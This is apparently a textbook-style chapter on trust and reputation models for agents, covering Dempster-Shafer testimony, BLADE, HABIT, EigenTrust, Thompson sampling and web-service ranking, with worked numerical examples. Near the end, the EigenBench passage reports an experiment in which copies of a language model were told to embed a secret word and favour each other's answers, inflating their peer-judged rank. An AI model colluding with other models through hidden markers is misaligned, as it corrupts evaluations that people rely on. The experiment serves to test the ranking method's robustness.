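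So far we have assumed that the exporter's program knows whom to ask. In a network without a central store of ratings, it first has to find raters who know the translator. In Yu and Singh's method, the client asks its neighbours, the few agents it contacts regularly. A neighbour that has dealt with the translator answers from its own experience. Otherwise, it can refer the client to other agents who might know. The client follows these referrals until it finds a witness, runs out of names or reaches the maximum chain length, which was six steps in their simulation.

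As in subjective logic, each witness uses its recent dealings with the provider to calculate and report a belief in the provider, a disbelief and an uncommitted remainder. The belief is the share of dealings that went well enough to pass an upper threshold, the disbelief is the share that fell below a lower threshold, and the remainder is the share in between.

The client combines testimonies by Dempster's rule, which comes from a theory of evidence by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Suppose two witnesses each assign 0.6 in favour of the translator and 0.1 against, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The rule multiplies each part of one testimony by each part of the other. The two parts in favour give 0.36, and each of the two pairings of a part in favour with an uncommitted part gives 0.18, for a total of 0.72 in favour. Likewise, the total against is 0.07, and 0.09 stays uncommitted. The remaining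 0.12 comes from pairs in which one witness is in favour and the other against. The rule drops these contradictory pairs and rescales the rest to add up to 1, which gives 0.82 in favour, 0.08 against and 0.10 uncommitted.

Two moderately favourable witnesses thus produce a strongly favourable opinion. This is reasonable if they speak from separate experience but wrong if one is repeating the other, which is why Yu and Singh are strict about rumours. Dropping the contradictions can also hide a serious conflict. If one witness assigns 0.9 for and 0.1 uncommitted, and another assigns 0.9 against and 0.1 uncommitted, the rule returns 0.47 for, 0.47 against and 0.05 uncommitted. The low uncommitted figure would mislead a client into thinking it knew a good deal about the translator.

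To deal with liars, the client gives each witness a weight, initially 1. It multiplies the witness's belief for and against by this weight and moves the difference to the uncommitted part. After dealing with the provider itself, the client compares the probability p that the testimony implied with its own rating of the service, q, and multiplies the weight by

1 − (1 − β)|p − q|

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. With β at one half, a witness that implied 0.9 for a service the client rates at 0.1 keeps 60% of its weight. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so a witness cannot build up credit by sending many true reports. But it cannot win back lost weight either. If clients rated services only as 0 or 1, an honest witness that implied 0.8 would lose a tenth of its weight the first time the provider did well.

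Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, of which ten reported the opposite of what they had seen, ten exaggerated upwards and ten exaggerated downwards. After 5,000 rounds, the average weight clients gave to the ten that reported the opposite had fallen from 1 to about 0.2. The clients' average error in predicting ratings had fallen from 0.31 to about 0.17, and it fell below 0.05 after 8,000 rounds. Asking more witnesses helped much less, since going from one witness to six at 5,000 rounds reduced the error only from 0.20 to 0.17. A client with limited time should therefore probably use it to learn which witnesses are reliable rather than to ask more of them. Finding witnesses also took time, as referrals reached about 10% of the available witnesses at the start and about half of them after 15,000 rounds.

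### Adding other kinds of evidence

REGRET, an early model, puts less emphasis on probability and more on social relations. After each deal, the client grades the provider between −1 and 1 on several attributes, such as price and quality. The provider's score on each attribute is an average of these grades, with more weight on recent ones. The client adds reports from witnesses, using a map of who deals with whom to choose the witnesses and judge their credibility. For instance, an agent that works closely with the translator may not be the best one to ask about it. When there is no direct evidence, the client uses what it knows about the provider's group.

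Teacy and colleagues object that REGRET's designers chose the weights purely by intuition, and that nobody can say how far the resulting score is from the best possible one. This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic but a weaker one of the idea of using relations, because a client can learn from them that the translator and its most enthusiastic rater have the same owner, which it could not have learned as quickly by counting past reports.

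FIRE combines four sources of evidence about a provider. The client uses its own experience, reports from witnesses it finds through referrals, and rules about roles or relationships, such as expecting good service from an agent with the same owner. The provider also collects signed references from satisfied clients and shows them to new ones. FIRE computes a score from each source and averages the scores, giving more weight to sources with plentiful and consistent evidence.

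A provider that wants the job will supply its references at once, whereas witnesses have little reason to answer a stranger's questions, and the client may not find them in time. The signature prevents the provider from altering a reference but not from leaving out the bad ones. A translator that did well on 12 of 20 contracts can show its five best, and a client that treats them as ordinary reports will estimate its success rate at 6/7, or 0.86, when the true rate is 0.6. FIRE therefore gives references the least weight of the four sources. They are most useful for telling a newcomer from a provider that has satisfied at least one client.

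FIRE deals less well with witnesses who lie. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir class it among the models that assume witnesses are honest but may be mistaken, whereas they list REGRET among those that allow for cheating. A client using FIRE in an open system would therefore need to add something like the second step of TRAVOS before including witnesses' reports in the average.

### Learning to read a biased rater

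TRAVOS and the weights of Yu and Singh both penalise a rater for differing from the client, which wastes information. Suppose a rater always gives three stars to suppliers that the client would give five. TRAVOS soon disregards the rater's reports because they are always wrong, yet the client could predict its own opinion perfectly by adding two stars to each.

BLADE, a later model, makes this kind of correction. The client compares a rater's past reports with its own experience of the same providers, and learns how the reports depend on the providers' actual behaviour. A rater that lies consistently might call 90% of good translators bad and 90% of bad ones good. If the client thinks a new translator is equally likely to be good or bad, and this rater calls it bad, Bayes' rule gives a 90% chance that it is good. The rater is therefore as informative as an honest one that is right 90% of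 the time. A rater is useless only if its reports have no connection with the truth, for example if it calls 70% of translators good regardless of how they perform. Bayes' rule then leaves the client's opinion unchanged, so the client needs no separate rule for discarding reports.

BLADE works only with a fixed set of grades, so a client has to convert a delivery time, for example, into a category such as "one to two days". HABIT, which Teacy and colleagues proposed in 2012, removes this restriction. Its lower level has separate statistical models for each source's reports about a provider and for the client's own experience, and each model can use whatever scale suits it. Its upper level learns how these models vary together across providers. If translators that a certain rater calls slow have tended to give the exporter accurate work, HABIT can use that rater's report about speed to predict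 accuracy.

The upper level also provides a starting estimate for providers that nobody has reported on, based on how earlier newcomers behaved. If most newcomers in a market turn out to be bad providers under new names, that estimate falls.

In simulations with graded outcomes, the only kind that both models can handle, HABIT was up to twice as accurate as BLADE at predicting how much a client would gain from a deal. Teacy and colleagues also report accurate predictions on data from real web servers. But both models need the client and the rater to have used several of the same providers, and the exporter's program may share none with most raters. Both also depend on a rater's bias staying the same. If a rater lies in one direction until a BLADE client has learned to reverse its reports, and then starts telling the truth, it will mislead that client more than a TRAVOS client, which would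 already be ignoring its reports.

### The ART competitions

Most of these models did well in simulations that their own designers had built. Researchers set up the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed so that agents from different teams could compete in the same game, and held international competitions every year from 2006 to 2008.

The agents in the game are art appraisers. Clients pay them to value paintings from different periods, and each appraiser knows some periods well and others badly. For a painting outside its expertise, an appraiser can buy opinions from competitors, as well as information about how reliable a competitor's opinions are. Sellers may lie about either. An appraiser that sells an opinion also decides how much to spend on preparing it, so a poor opinion can result from lack of expertise, low spending or deliberate deception. The appraisers later learn the true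 values and can check what they bought. Accurate appraisers attract more clients in later rounds, and the agent with the most money at the end wins.

A Southampton team that included several of the designers of TRAVOS won the ART competition in 2006 with an agent called IAM. Teacy, Huynh and colleagues explain in *The ART of IAM* that the name stands for "intelligent, abstemious and moral". The agent built statistical models of its competitors, used them to spend sparingly, and answered honestly when other agents asked for its opinion. The team won again the next year, according to the University of Southampton's *IAM agent repeats trust success in ART competition* (2007). Teacy and colleagues later cited the competition as evidence for probabilistic methods, since the winners in two of the three years had used them. But the same team won both times, so this is weaker evidence than wins by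 two independent teams would be.

The game is also a doubtful test of how to use other agents' reports. An appraiser meets the same few competitors repeatedly and can check their opinions against the true values, so it soon learns from direct experience whose opinions are worth buying. It has little need to pay a third party for reputation information, which most of the models in this section were designed to handle. The exporter's program, by contrast, has many providers, few repeat orders and no reliable way to check the Polish. Bank balance is also a crude measure because it rewards thrift and good pricing as well as good judgement of others, so an agent could rank its competitors perfectly and still lose by buying too many opinions.

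## How can peers combine their ratings into one ranking?

In TRAVOS and similar methods, a client judges a rater by its own history with that rater, but in a network of many thousands of strangers it rarely has any. The client could instead rely on what other peers think of the rater, and judge those peers in the same way. Each peer's score then depends on the scores of others, and an algorithm called EigenTrust computes the definite solution to this circular problem.

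Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, where peers download files from one another (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003). Malicious peers answered almost any search with decoy files that did not work. Blocking each decoy was hopeless because a peer can produce an unlimited number of them, so the designers tried to identify the peers responsible. They assumed that a peer that provides genuine files will probably also rate others honestly.

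### From ratings to a ranking

Each peer i first subtracts its bad downloads from peer j from its good ones, which gives a local score sᵢⱼ. It then replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the total:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Suppose a peer has had 10 good files and 2 bad ones from one provider, 3 good and 1 bad from another, and 1 good and 6 bad from a third. The local scores are 8, 2 and −5, and the normalised scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Normalising gives every peer one unit of trust to divide among the others, so a malicious peer can't give its friends a score of a million.

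To judge a provider it has never dealt with, a peer asks the peers it trusts and weights each answer by its trust in the peer that gave it. If it trusts j at 0.8 and j trusts k at 0.5, j's answer adds 0.4 to its trust in k. It can then ask the peers that those peers trust, and so on. If the ratings connect all the peers, every peer that keeps going arrives at the same scores, except in special cases where the scores cycle forever.

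The network can therefore compute the scores once for everybody. Each peer starts with an equal share of trust and passes it on to the peers it has rated, in proportion to the normalised scores it gave them. The peers repeat this until the shares stop changing. If C is the table of normalised scores and t the list of shares, each round replaces t with Cᵀt. The final t is an eigenvector of Cᵀ, which gives EigenTrust its name. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, works similarly, with links in place of ratings. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the shares settled in fewer than ten rounds.

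In a network of three peers, A rates only B, B splits its trust equally between A and C, and C rates only A. The shares settle at 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. A then passes 0.4 to B, B passes 0.2 each to A and C, and C passes 0.2 to A, so the shares stay the same.

### Why a closed group traps trust

Now D and E join and rate only each other. If all five peers start with 0.2, D and E pass their shares back and forth and keep 40% of all trust, although nobody else has vouched for them. If C gave them even a little of its trust, they would eventually hold all the trust in the network, since trust could flow into the pair but never out.

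EigenTrust deals with this by naming some peers that everyone trusts in advance, such as the network's designers and first users. The list p divides one unit of trust among them. In every round, each peer gives up a fraction a of its share, which goes to the peers in p:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Peers that have rated nobody pass all their trust to the peers in p. If A is the only peer trusted in advance and a is 0.1, D and E lose a tenth of their trust in every round and receive none, so their scores fall to zero.

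This protection fails if somebody outside the group makes a mistake. If D sends C some genuine files and C gives D half its trust, the pair ends up with about 44% of the total trust.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | – | – |
| D and E join, no peers trusted in advance | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A trusted in advance, a = 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
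| C also gives D half its trust | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Only 0.044 flows from C to D in each round, but the pair loses a tenth of its trust per round, so it accumulates ten times that amount. D now ranks above B, the only peer that A recommends. In general, a group that rates only its own members multiplies the trust it receives by 1/a. Raising a to 0.2 would cut the pair's share to 23% but would also make the ranking depend more heavily on A.

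### How well did it work in simulations?

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which 3 of 63 good peers were trusted in advance, and added malicious peers until they made up 70% of the total. Downloaders picked a source at random, but peers with higher scores were more likely to be chosen. Downloaders also had a 10% chance of trying a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers could get started. Good peers uploaded a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

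In one test, the malicious peers uploaded only fake files and rated one another highly in a chain. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake if downloaders ignored the scores, and about 10% if they used them. This result depended on the peers trusted in advance, because without them the chain greatly raised its members' scores.

The attackers did better when they also served genuine files. With 20 malicious peers and 53 good ones, they did the most damage by serving genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. They got more fakes downloaded per genuine upload when some of them acted as spies, serving only genuine files and giving all their trust to partners that served only fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, the group got about 5,000 fakes downloaded, compared with about 2,500 when every attacker served both kinds of file. Spies violate the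 assumption that peers who provide good files also rate others honestly, and they can't be detected from their own uploads.

EigenTrust does not protect against a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred requests, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. The peer's local scores remain excellent because its 99 good files outweigh the bad one.

### Who keeps the scores?

A peer that computed its own score could invent it, so EigenTrust has several other peers, called score managers, compute it instead. A hash function turns each peer's identifier into a position in a shared address space, and the peer responsible for that position becomes one of its score managers. Using several hash functions gives each peer several managers, and a client that wants the score asks all of them and accepts the majority answer. Peers cannot choose their position, and managers do not know whose score they are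 computing, so managers cannot easily favour peers they collude with.

A malicious group with more than 40% of the network could still swing these votes. The simulations gave good results with up to 70% malicious peers, but they assumed that the managers computed every score correctly, and the voting might no longer ensure that at such levels. An attacker can easily create enough Sybil identities to form such a majority, and no useful ranking that treats all identities alike can fully resist them.

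*PeerTrust* (Xiong and Liu, 2004) stores the ratings themselves. Each rater signs its ratings to prevent tampering, and several peers keep copies, which makes a rating harder to withhold.

### EigenTrust on real data

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, ran EigenTrust on a month of logs from Maze, a Chinese network, covering 161,000 users and 32 million transfers. Maze itself used a points system, which some users cheated by repeatedly sending each other the same files. The researchers chose ten well-known users as the peers trusted in advance, set *a* to 0.1, and measured trust by how much each user had downloaded from each other user.

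Several of the suspected cheats got high scores. One of them, whom the researchers call Larry, had uploaded 29.7 GB, nearly all of it to partners in the scheme. But a user trusted in advance had also downloaded 734 KB from him, which raised his score about eightfold and his rank from 1,905th to 334th. Normalisation helps to explain the jump, because the trusted user had downloaded only 124 MB in total. Even a small file therefore earned 0.6% of that user's trust, and the trust of a user trusted in advance has a large effect on scores. Larry's position was much like D's after C's mistake, except that here a user trusted in advance made the mistake. Choosing honest people for p is therefore not enough if they download from anyone who has the file.

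Wayne, an apparently honest user, had the opposite problem. He served 722 clients, mostly at his own university. Users there downloaded 5.6 TB from outside but uploaded only 172 GB to outsiders, so trust flowed out of the university and little came back. Wayne was one of 551 users whose scores were about a thousand times lower than those of others with similar uploads. EigenTrust's scores correctly reflected that the university took more than it gave, but this was no reason for Wayne's fellow students to avoid him.

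### What the ranking leaves out

EigenTrust scores are relative. If peer A trusts only peer B, it passes all its trust to B, whether B has sent it one good file or a thousand. A peer that has served A badly gets the same zero from A as a stranger. Awasthi and Singh (2016), in *Absolute Trust*, object that if every peer answering a request is malicious, a client can use a relative ranking only to find the least bad one. The scores also add up to 1 across the network, so they shrink as it grows, and a client cannot set a fixed minimum such as 0.8.

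The method also gives no weight to ratings from peers that only consume. Kamvar and colleagues cite a finding that as many as 25% of Gnutella's peers shared no files. Nobody would rate such peers, so unless they were trusted in advance, their scores would be zero and their ratings would be ignored. The exporter's program is in the same position because it only buys translations. A market that separates buyers from sellers would need some other way to decide which buyers' ratings to believe.

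PeerTrust avoids the first of these problems by scoring each provider on the average satisfaction its clients report, weighted by each rater's credibility. A provider that cheats honest clients a quarter of the time therefore scores about 0.75, regardless of the network's size. The full formula can also give large transactions more weight and reward peers for submitting ratings.

### One ranking or many?

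Wayne's case raises the question of whether everyone should share one ranking. In the worked example, trusting A in advance produces exactly the scores that A would compute by starting from its own position. The "global" ranking is therefore A's personal ranking, which everyone else has to use.

Early reputation systems included both global and personal rankings. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) contrasts Sporas, which gives each user a single public score, with Histos, which computes a score from the network of ratings as seen by the user who asks.

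*Controversial Users Demand Local Trust Metrics* (Massa and Avesani, 2005) reports that a significant share of users on the review site Epinions were trusted by many people and distrusted by many others. No single score for such a user can be right for both groups. Personal rankings let the groups differ, but *Trust Metrics on Controversial Users* (Massa and Avesani, 2007) warns that they risk "echo chambers", while a single shared ranking risks the "tyranny of the majority". For example, if D ranks the five peers from its own position, it gives itself 0.53, E 0.47 and the other three nothing.

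As a compromise, Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer average the global scores with its own local ones. The peer can then avoid a provider that has treated it badly, even if that provider treats everybody else well.

PeerTrust offers a global and a personal way to measure a rater's credibility. The global version uses the rater's own trust score, much as EigenTrust does. The personal version compares the rater's opinions with the client's. It subtracts from 1 the root-mean-square difference between their average ratings of the providers both have used. If the exporter's program rates three translators at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, a rater that gives them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 has a credibility of 0.9. A rater that gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 has a credibility of 0.33.

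Xiong and Liu compared the versions in simulations with 128 peers, a quarter of them malicious by default. When malicious peers lied independently, the global version worked until they became the majority, after which it identified good peers as bad and vice versa. When they colluded by inventing transactions and praising one another, clients using the global version picked a malicious partner every time, whereas choosing at random would have succeeded about three times in four. This version has no peers trusted in advance, so a closed group can raise its own scores. The personal version worked in both tests because the colluders' ratings were very different from an honest client's. But each simulated peer had made about 100 transactions with the other 127, so honest peers had many partners in common. The exporter's program lacks that advantage.

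### Uses in 2025 and 2026

EigenTrust now ranks people on Farcaster, a social network whose data anyone can read. Karma3 Labs' *Profile Ranking Algorithms* describes how the company builds a network of trust from follows, reposts, mentions and comments, then runs EigenTrust on it. The network can be personal to each user. According to EigenCloud, a company whose computing service the related OpenRank protocol uses, more than 500 giveaways of crypto tokens have relied on OpenRank. These ratings are weaker evidence than those in the original design, because following someone takes almost no effort and need not come after a transaction, and the giveaways give people a reason to fake follows.

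Designs for networks of AI agents mostly change the list p or divide the ranking by subject. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, combines beta scores with EigenTrust and suggests using agents that administrators endorse as p. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) recalculates p from evidence about each agent's conduct and keeps a separate ranking for each topic, so that an agent cannot earn trust on easy topics and exploit it on others. *TrustFlow* (2026) replaces the single score with a list of scores by subject. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) spreads reputation along chains of delegated work and discards old evidence when a provider changes the model behind its service. Other designs have no shared ranking. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, each agent keeps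 its own table and accepts reports only from witnesses that it trusts or that roughly agree with it.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses EigenTrust to rank language models by having them judge one another's answers. In a test of the method, 15 models chose between each other's answers to graduate-level science questions without access to the correct ones. The resulting ranking was close to the true order of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77. EigenTrust weights each judge by its own score, but the scores ran only from 0.048 to 0.076. Every judge therefore had a fairly similar say, and a plain average would probably have given much the same ranking.

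Chang and colleagues also tested a closed group by instructing up to five copies of a model to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. Three ordinary versions of the model took part alongside them. The group's scores rose quickly as it grew, even though its members did not always follow the instruction to prefer each other's answers. The researchers expect that a more forceful prompt would put the group at the top of the ranking once it was in the majority.

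## How does a trust score become a choice of service?

Whether a client should place an order depends on its trust score for the provider and on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a good translation of the contract is worth 10 to the exporter after the fee, and a bad one costs it 40, because the fee is gone and the customer may walk away. In general, if success brings a gain G, failure brings a loss L and the trust score is p, an order brings on average

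pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). For the contract the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8.

An established translator with 90 good deliveries in 100 has a beta score of 91/102, or 0.89, so an order with it gains 4.6 on average. A newcomer with two good deliveries in two scores 3/4, or 0.75, so an order with it loses 2.5 on average. The client should choose the established translator, even though the newcomer has never failed.

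The threshold falls when a failure would cost less. With G still at 10, the newcomer becomes acceptable once that cost is below 30. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly proposes capping the value of transactions for AI agents with low trust and making oversight of them mandatory, while letting those with a high reputation work with little intervention. Oversight helps because it reduces the loss. If a lawyer's quick check costs 2 and cuts the damage from a bad translation from 40 to 15, success brings 8 and failure costs 17. The threshold is then 17/25, or 0.68, and the newcomer passes.

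The threshold rises if the client has a good alternative. Suppose a human translator whom the exporter has used for years would bring a guaranteed gain of 6. A software service now needs an expected gain above 6 instead of above zero, which requires a score above 46/50, or 0.92. Even the established service scores below that.

The rule uses only the score and ignores how much evidence is behind it. That is correct for a single order if the client's model is sound and the client can afford the loss, but a cautious owner may also want to consider the amount of evidence. *The effect of reputation on trust decisions in inter-enterprise collaborations* (Ruohomaa, 2012) presents a system that automates routine decisions between companies but refers a case to a person when there is too little information or the stakes are too high. Such a system needs to measure how good its information is, and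 it could use the confidence figure from TRAVOS.

### The trouble with always taking the top score

If several providers pass the threshold at the same price, an agent can simply choose the one with the highest score. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems*, call this the greedy approach and find that most trust models use it. Although it is the best choice for the next order, it can be a bad policy over many orders.

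Suppose the client knows nothing about two translators, A and B. A's true success rate is 0.7 and B's is 0.9, but both start with a score of 0.5. The client tries A first, and when scores are tied it stays with the provider it used last. B gets an order only if A's failures outnumber its successes, because only then does A's score drop below 0.5. The chance that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. In the other 57% of cases, the client uses the worse translator forever.

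The effect of bad luck can last just as long. If the client tries B first, the delivery has a one in ten chance of failing, which would drop B's score to 0.33. The client would then move to A and probably never come back, because A's score would have to fall below 0.33 first and B cannot repair its own score without orders. If clients share one ranking, B can lose everyone's business after a single unlucky delivery.

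A strict threshold makes matters worse for newcomers. A stranger scores 0.5, so a client that insists on 0.8 would never try anybody.

### Exploration as a bandit problem

Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Every pull wins or loses money and reveals something about the machine. The gambler has to divide the pulls between the machine that looks best so far (exploitation) and machines that might turn out to be better (exploration).

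The simplest solution is to choose a provider at random for a fixed share of orders, say 15%, and the provider with the top score for the rest. This gives every provider a chance, but the client keeps sending some orders to providers known to be bad.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, wastes fewer orders. It works directly with the beta curves that the client already has:

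1. For each provider, the client draws a random number from that provider's beta curve. Values where the curve is high are more likely to come up.
2. It gives the order to the provider with the highest draw.
3. It adds the outcome to that provider's count of good or bad deliveries, which changes the curve.
4. It repeats the procedure for the next order.

The established translator's curve is narrow, so its draws are nearly always close to 0.89. The newcomer's curve is wide, and its draw is higher than the established translator's about 29% of the time. A good delivery would raise the newcomer's chance of getting the following order to 36%, and a bad one would lower it to 6%. A complete stranger would start with an 11% chance against the established translator. The client therefore explores most when it has more to learn about the translators, and gradually stops as the curves narrow.

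Thompson sampling ignores how much the client may lose by trying a particular provider. Giving the 40-page contract to the newcomer sacrifices the 4.6 that the established translator would have brought and loses a further 2.5 on average, for a total loss of 7.1. One method in the survey by Yu and colleagues weighs such losses by adding the *expected value of perfect information* to each provider's expected gain. This value is what the client would gain on average by learning the provider's true success rate. For the newcomer, it is about 0.8 for every future contract of the same kind, if we treat the established translator's rate as known. Even if one delivery revealed the newcomer's true rate, the client would need nine more such contracts to recover the loss. Trying the newcomer on a short letter with a tenth of the stakes would lose only 0.7. Testing newcomers on small jobs is therefore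 sensible, although a strategic provider may pass the test and cheat later.

Providers also change, so a client that has stopped exploring may miss an improvement. Another method in the survey keeps a slow-moving and a fast-moving score for each provider and measures recent change by the average gap between them. The larger the gap, the more widely the client spreads its orders. If there is no gap, it always chooses the provider with the top score. This should work well in a market where providers change often, but in a stable one a provider that took the lead through early luck keeps it, because providers that get no orders produce no gap.

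### Comparing web services

Researchers applied many of these ideas to web services, which are programs that other programs call over the internet through standard messages. A provider describes its service in a language called WSDL, which sets out the operations that a client can call, the format of the messages and the address to send them to. A registry then lets clients search the descriptions. Maximilien and Singh (2004), in *Toward Autonomic Web Services Trust and Selection*, point out that the standards cover finding a service and connecting to it but skip the step in between, choosing one. (A language-model agent may skip the calculations below and simply pick a service after reading what the providers have written.)

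To choose a service, a client needs to know quality attributes such as response time, price and availability (the share of time the service can be reached). Software can measure these objectively. Other attributes depend on the user's experience, and *A Framework and Ontology for Dynamic Web Services Selection* (2004) classes them as subjective.

The attributes come in different units, and more is better for some but worse for others. Liu, Ngu and Zeng (2004), in *QoS Computation and Policing in Dynamic Web Service Selection*, put them on a common scale. If more is better, their formula divides a provider's value by the average for all providers. If less is better, it divides the average by the value. In their example, the phone company ABC charges 25 and its competitor BTT charges 40. The average is 32.5, so ABC gets 1.3 for price and BTT gets 0.81. Scores are capped at 5 so that a free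 service doesn't get an infinite score.

The method then adds up related criteria in groups. Contract terms, for instance, include the refund for a failed service and the penalty for cancelling. It divides each group's total by the average total for that group, so that a group doesn't count for more just because it has more criteria. Finally, it multiplies each group's score by a weight that the user chooses, and adds the results. With all weights at 1, the formulas give:

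| | ABC | BTT | ABC's score | BTT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 25 | 40 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| Response time in seconds | 100 | 40 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| User rating | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Contract terms | worse | better | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| Total | | | 3.28 | 4.72 |

Liu and colleagues tested whether the weights let users get what they want. They report that ABC won by 4.28 to 3.94 when price counted double, and BTT won by 5.44 to 4.68 when service counted double. But if these two companies are the only ones on the list, the published formulas put ABC ahead only when price counts more than four times as much as each of the other groups, so a user who enters "2" for price may not get a ranking that reflects it. Liu and colleagues also found that the total rose almost four times as fast with the weight on service as with the weight on price, and they advise adjusting the weights once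 a registry has been in use for a while.

Another weakness of scores that depend on averages is that a new company can reverse the ranking of two existing ones, even if neither of them has changed. If only price and user rating count, equally weighted, ABC beats BTT by 2.12 to 1.88. If a third company joins that charges 10 and has a rating of 0, BTT comes first with 2.12, ABC drops to 2.06 and the third company gets 1.82. BTT's owner could therefore win customers just by registering a useless third company.

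The total also doesn't show whether any of the services is worth using. If all of them are equally bad, each gets exactly 4. A low price can also offset poor reliability in the total. It seems better to first remove every provider whose trust score is below L/(G + L), then use the weighted total only to rank the rest.

### Checking what providers advertise

A provider can advertise any response time it likes, so Liu and colleagues accept its word only for terms fixed in advance, such as price and penalties. The clients' own software measures response time on every call and sends it to the registry, so the registry doesn't have to test thousands of services constantly. Users supply the ratings. If a provider often departs from its advertised terms, the registry can count the difference against its reputation.

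The system gives each user a pair of keys, which the provider must authenticate when the user uses the service. This keeps people who have never been customers from submitting ratings, such as bad ratings of a competitor. It does little against a provider that authenticates customers it has invented.

Maximilien and Singh place a software agent between the client and the service. The provider publishes a policy, for example a typical response time of 60 milliseconds within a range of 50 to 100, and the client states its preferred value and the range it will accept. The agent finds the services with the right interface, compares each provider's policy with the client's preferences, and adjusts the comparison using measurements shared by other clients' agents, giving recent ones more weight. It then monitors the calls and can switch to another service after a failure or when the measured quality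 leaves the acceptable range.

The researchers tested the agents on 15 simulated services that sort lists of numbers, in three pools of five: slow, medium and fast. The clients formed three groups of five, and each group had a policy that suited one of the pools. In each pool, the researchers degraded four of the five services with delays, faults and downtime. Agents without access to shared measurements chose at random within the suitable pool, while those with access gradually converged on its one good service. When the degradation began only after a service's fourth call, the agents with access still found the good service but took longer.

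Once this method has led agents to abandon a bad service, nobody notices if it improves. Maximilien and Singh suggest adding "explorer agents" to try such services again. Someone would have to pay for the explorers, since each client would rather let others test the services and then use their results.

The shared measurements in this test were all honest. Vu, Hauswirth and Aberer, in *QoS-based Service Selection and Ranking with Trust and Reputation Management*, consider false ratings from dishonest providers and users the key problem in choosing services by quality, and add a trust and reputation method to the ranking to detect them. False ratings are easier to detect for objective attributes than for translations, because a registry could run a few test clients and compare their measurements with users' reports. If the test clients wait 100 milliseconds for a service and a rater claims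 10, the registry has good grounds to doubt that rater's other reports. But a provider that recognises the test clients could serve them faster than everyone else.

### Services made of other services

The exporter may need more than one service. If the contract is a scanned document, one service has to extract the text, another to translate it and a third to restore the layout. Ruohomaa gives the example of holiday packages, which combine transport, accommodation and activities from separate companies.

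If each of three services succeeds 95% of the time and they fail independently, all three succeed 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Ten such services all succeed 60% of the time. To keep a chain of three above the threshold of 0.8, each service needs a success rate of about 0.93. If the client notices a failure in time to switch to a backup translator, the translation step succeeds 99.75% of the time instead of 95%, unless both translators run on the same host and fail together.

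Prices and response times add up along the chain, so choosing the best service for each step may not produce the best chain. The most reliable translator might be so slow that the whole job misses its deadline. The client therefore has to compare complete plans. With 20 candidates for each step, a three-step job has 8,000 possible plans and a ten-step job has about ten trillion. Maximilien and Singh describe work by Zeng and colleagues that uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the best plan.

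When the finished document is wrong, the client also has to work out which service to blame. Suppose the extraction service succeeds 99% of the time, the translator 95% and the layout service 80%. The chain then fails about 25% of the time. If the client records each failure against all three services, their scores all drift towards 0.75, and even the extraction service falls below the threshold.

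Bayes' rule divides the blame more fairly. Given that the chain has failed, there is a 4% chance that the extraction service failed, a 20% chance that the translator did and an 81% chance that the layout service did. (These add up to more than 100% because two services can fail at once.) The client can add each probability to that service's failure count and the remainder to its success count. But this calculation relies on the client's existing scores, so a service with a poor record will keep attracting blame even after it improves. If the same three services always work together and the client sees only the final document, it can't work out each service's success rate however many orders it places, because the outcomes show only the success rate of the whole chain.

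The client can get better evidence by checking the work between steps, or by using the services in different combinations. If the layout service fails with three different translators, the translators are probably not at fault. Checks between steps also keep a translator from being blamed for faithfully translating garbled text. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a more serious version of this problem, in which a trustworthy agent strictly carries out a person's malicious instructions and its reputation suffers unfairly.

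### What happens when everyone picks the best provider

Maximilien and Singh's simulated clients made their calls one at a time, so the service everyone preferred never had a queue. Most trust models similarly assume that a provider can serve any number of clients without its service getting worse. Yu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a computerised service or a YouTube video, but not for human workers on a crowdsourcing site. A language-model service with a fixed number of processors can also become overloaded.

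They describe the situation as a congestion game, in which the result of a choice depends on how many others make it. Commuting is the usual example, since the route that is fastest when empty may be slow once everyone takes it. In their version, a client's cost rises with the provider's delay, which depends on its load, and falls with the provider's reputation. They also change the beta score to count any result that arrives after the deadline as a failure, however good it is.

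They simulated 1,000 clients and 200 providers for 500 time steps to find out how this affects reputations. Half the providers produced correct results 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Each provider could handle ten requests per step, and a request expired after three steps. Clients chose the provider with the highest score 85% of the time and a random one otherwise.

The reliable providers' scores went up and down in cycles. At first a provider had few clients, served them well and built up a good score. The score then attracted more clients than the provider could handle, requests missed their deadlines, and the score fell until the clients left. The reliable providers' scores averaged about 0.53, although these providers did the work correctly 90% of the time. A client with our exporter's threshold of 0.8 would have rejected them.

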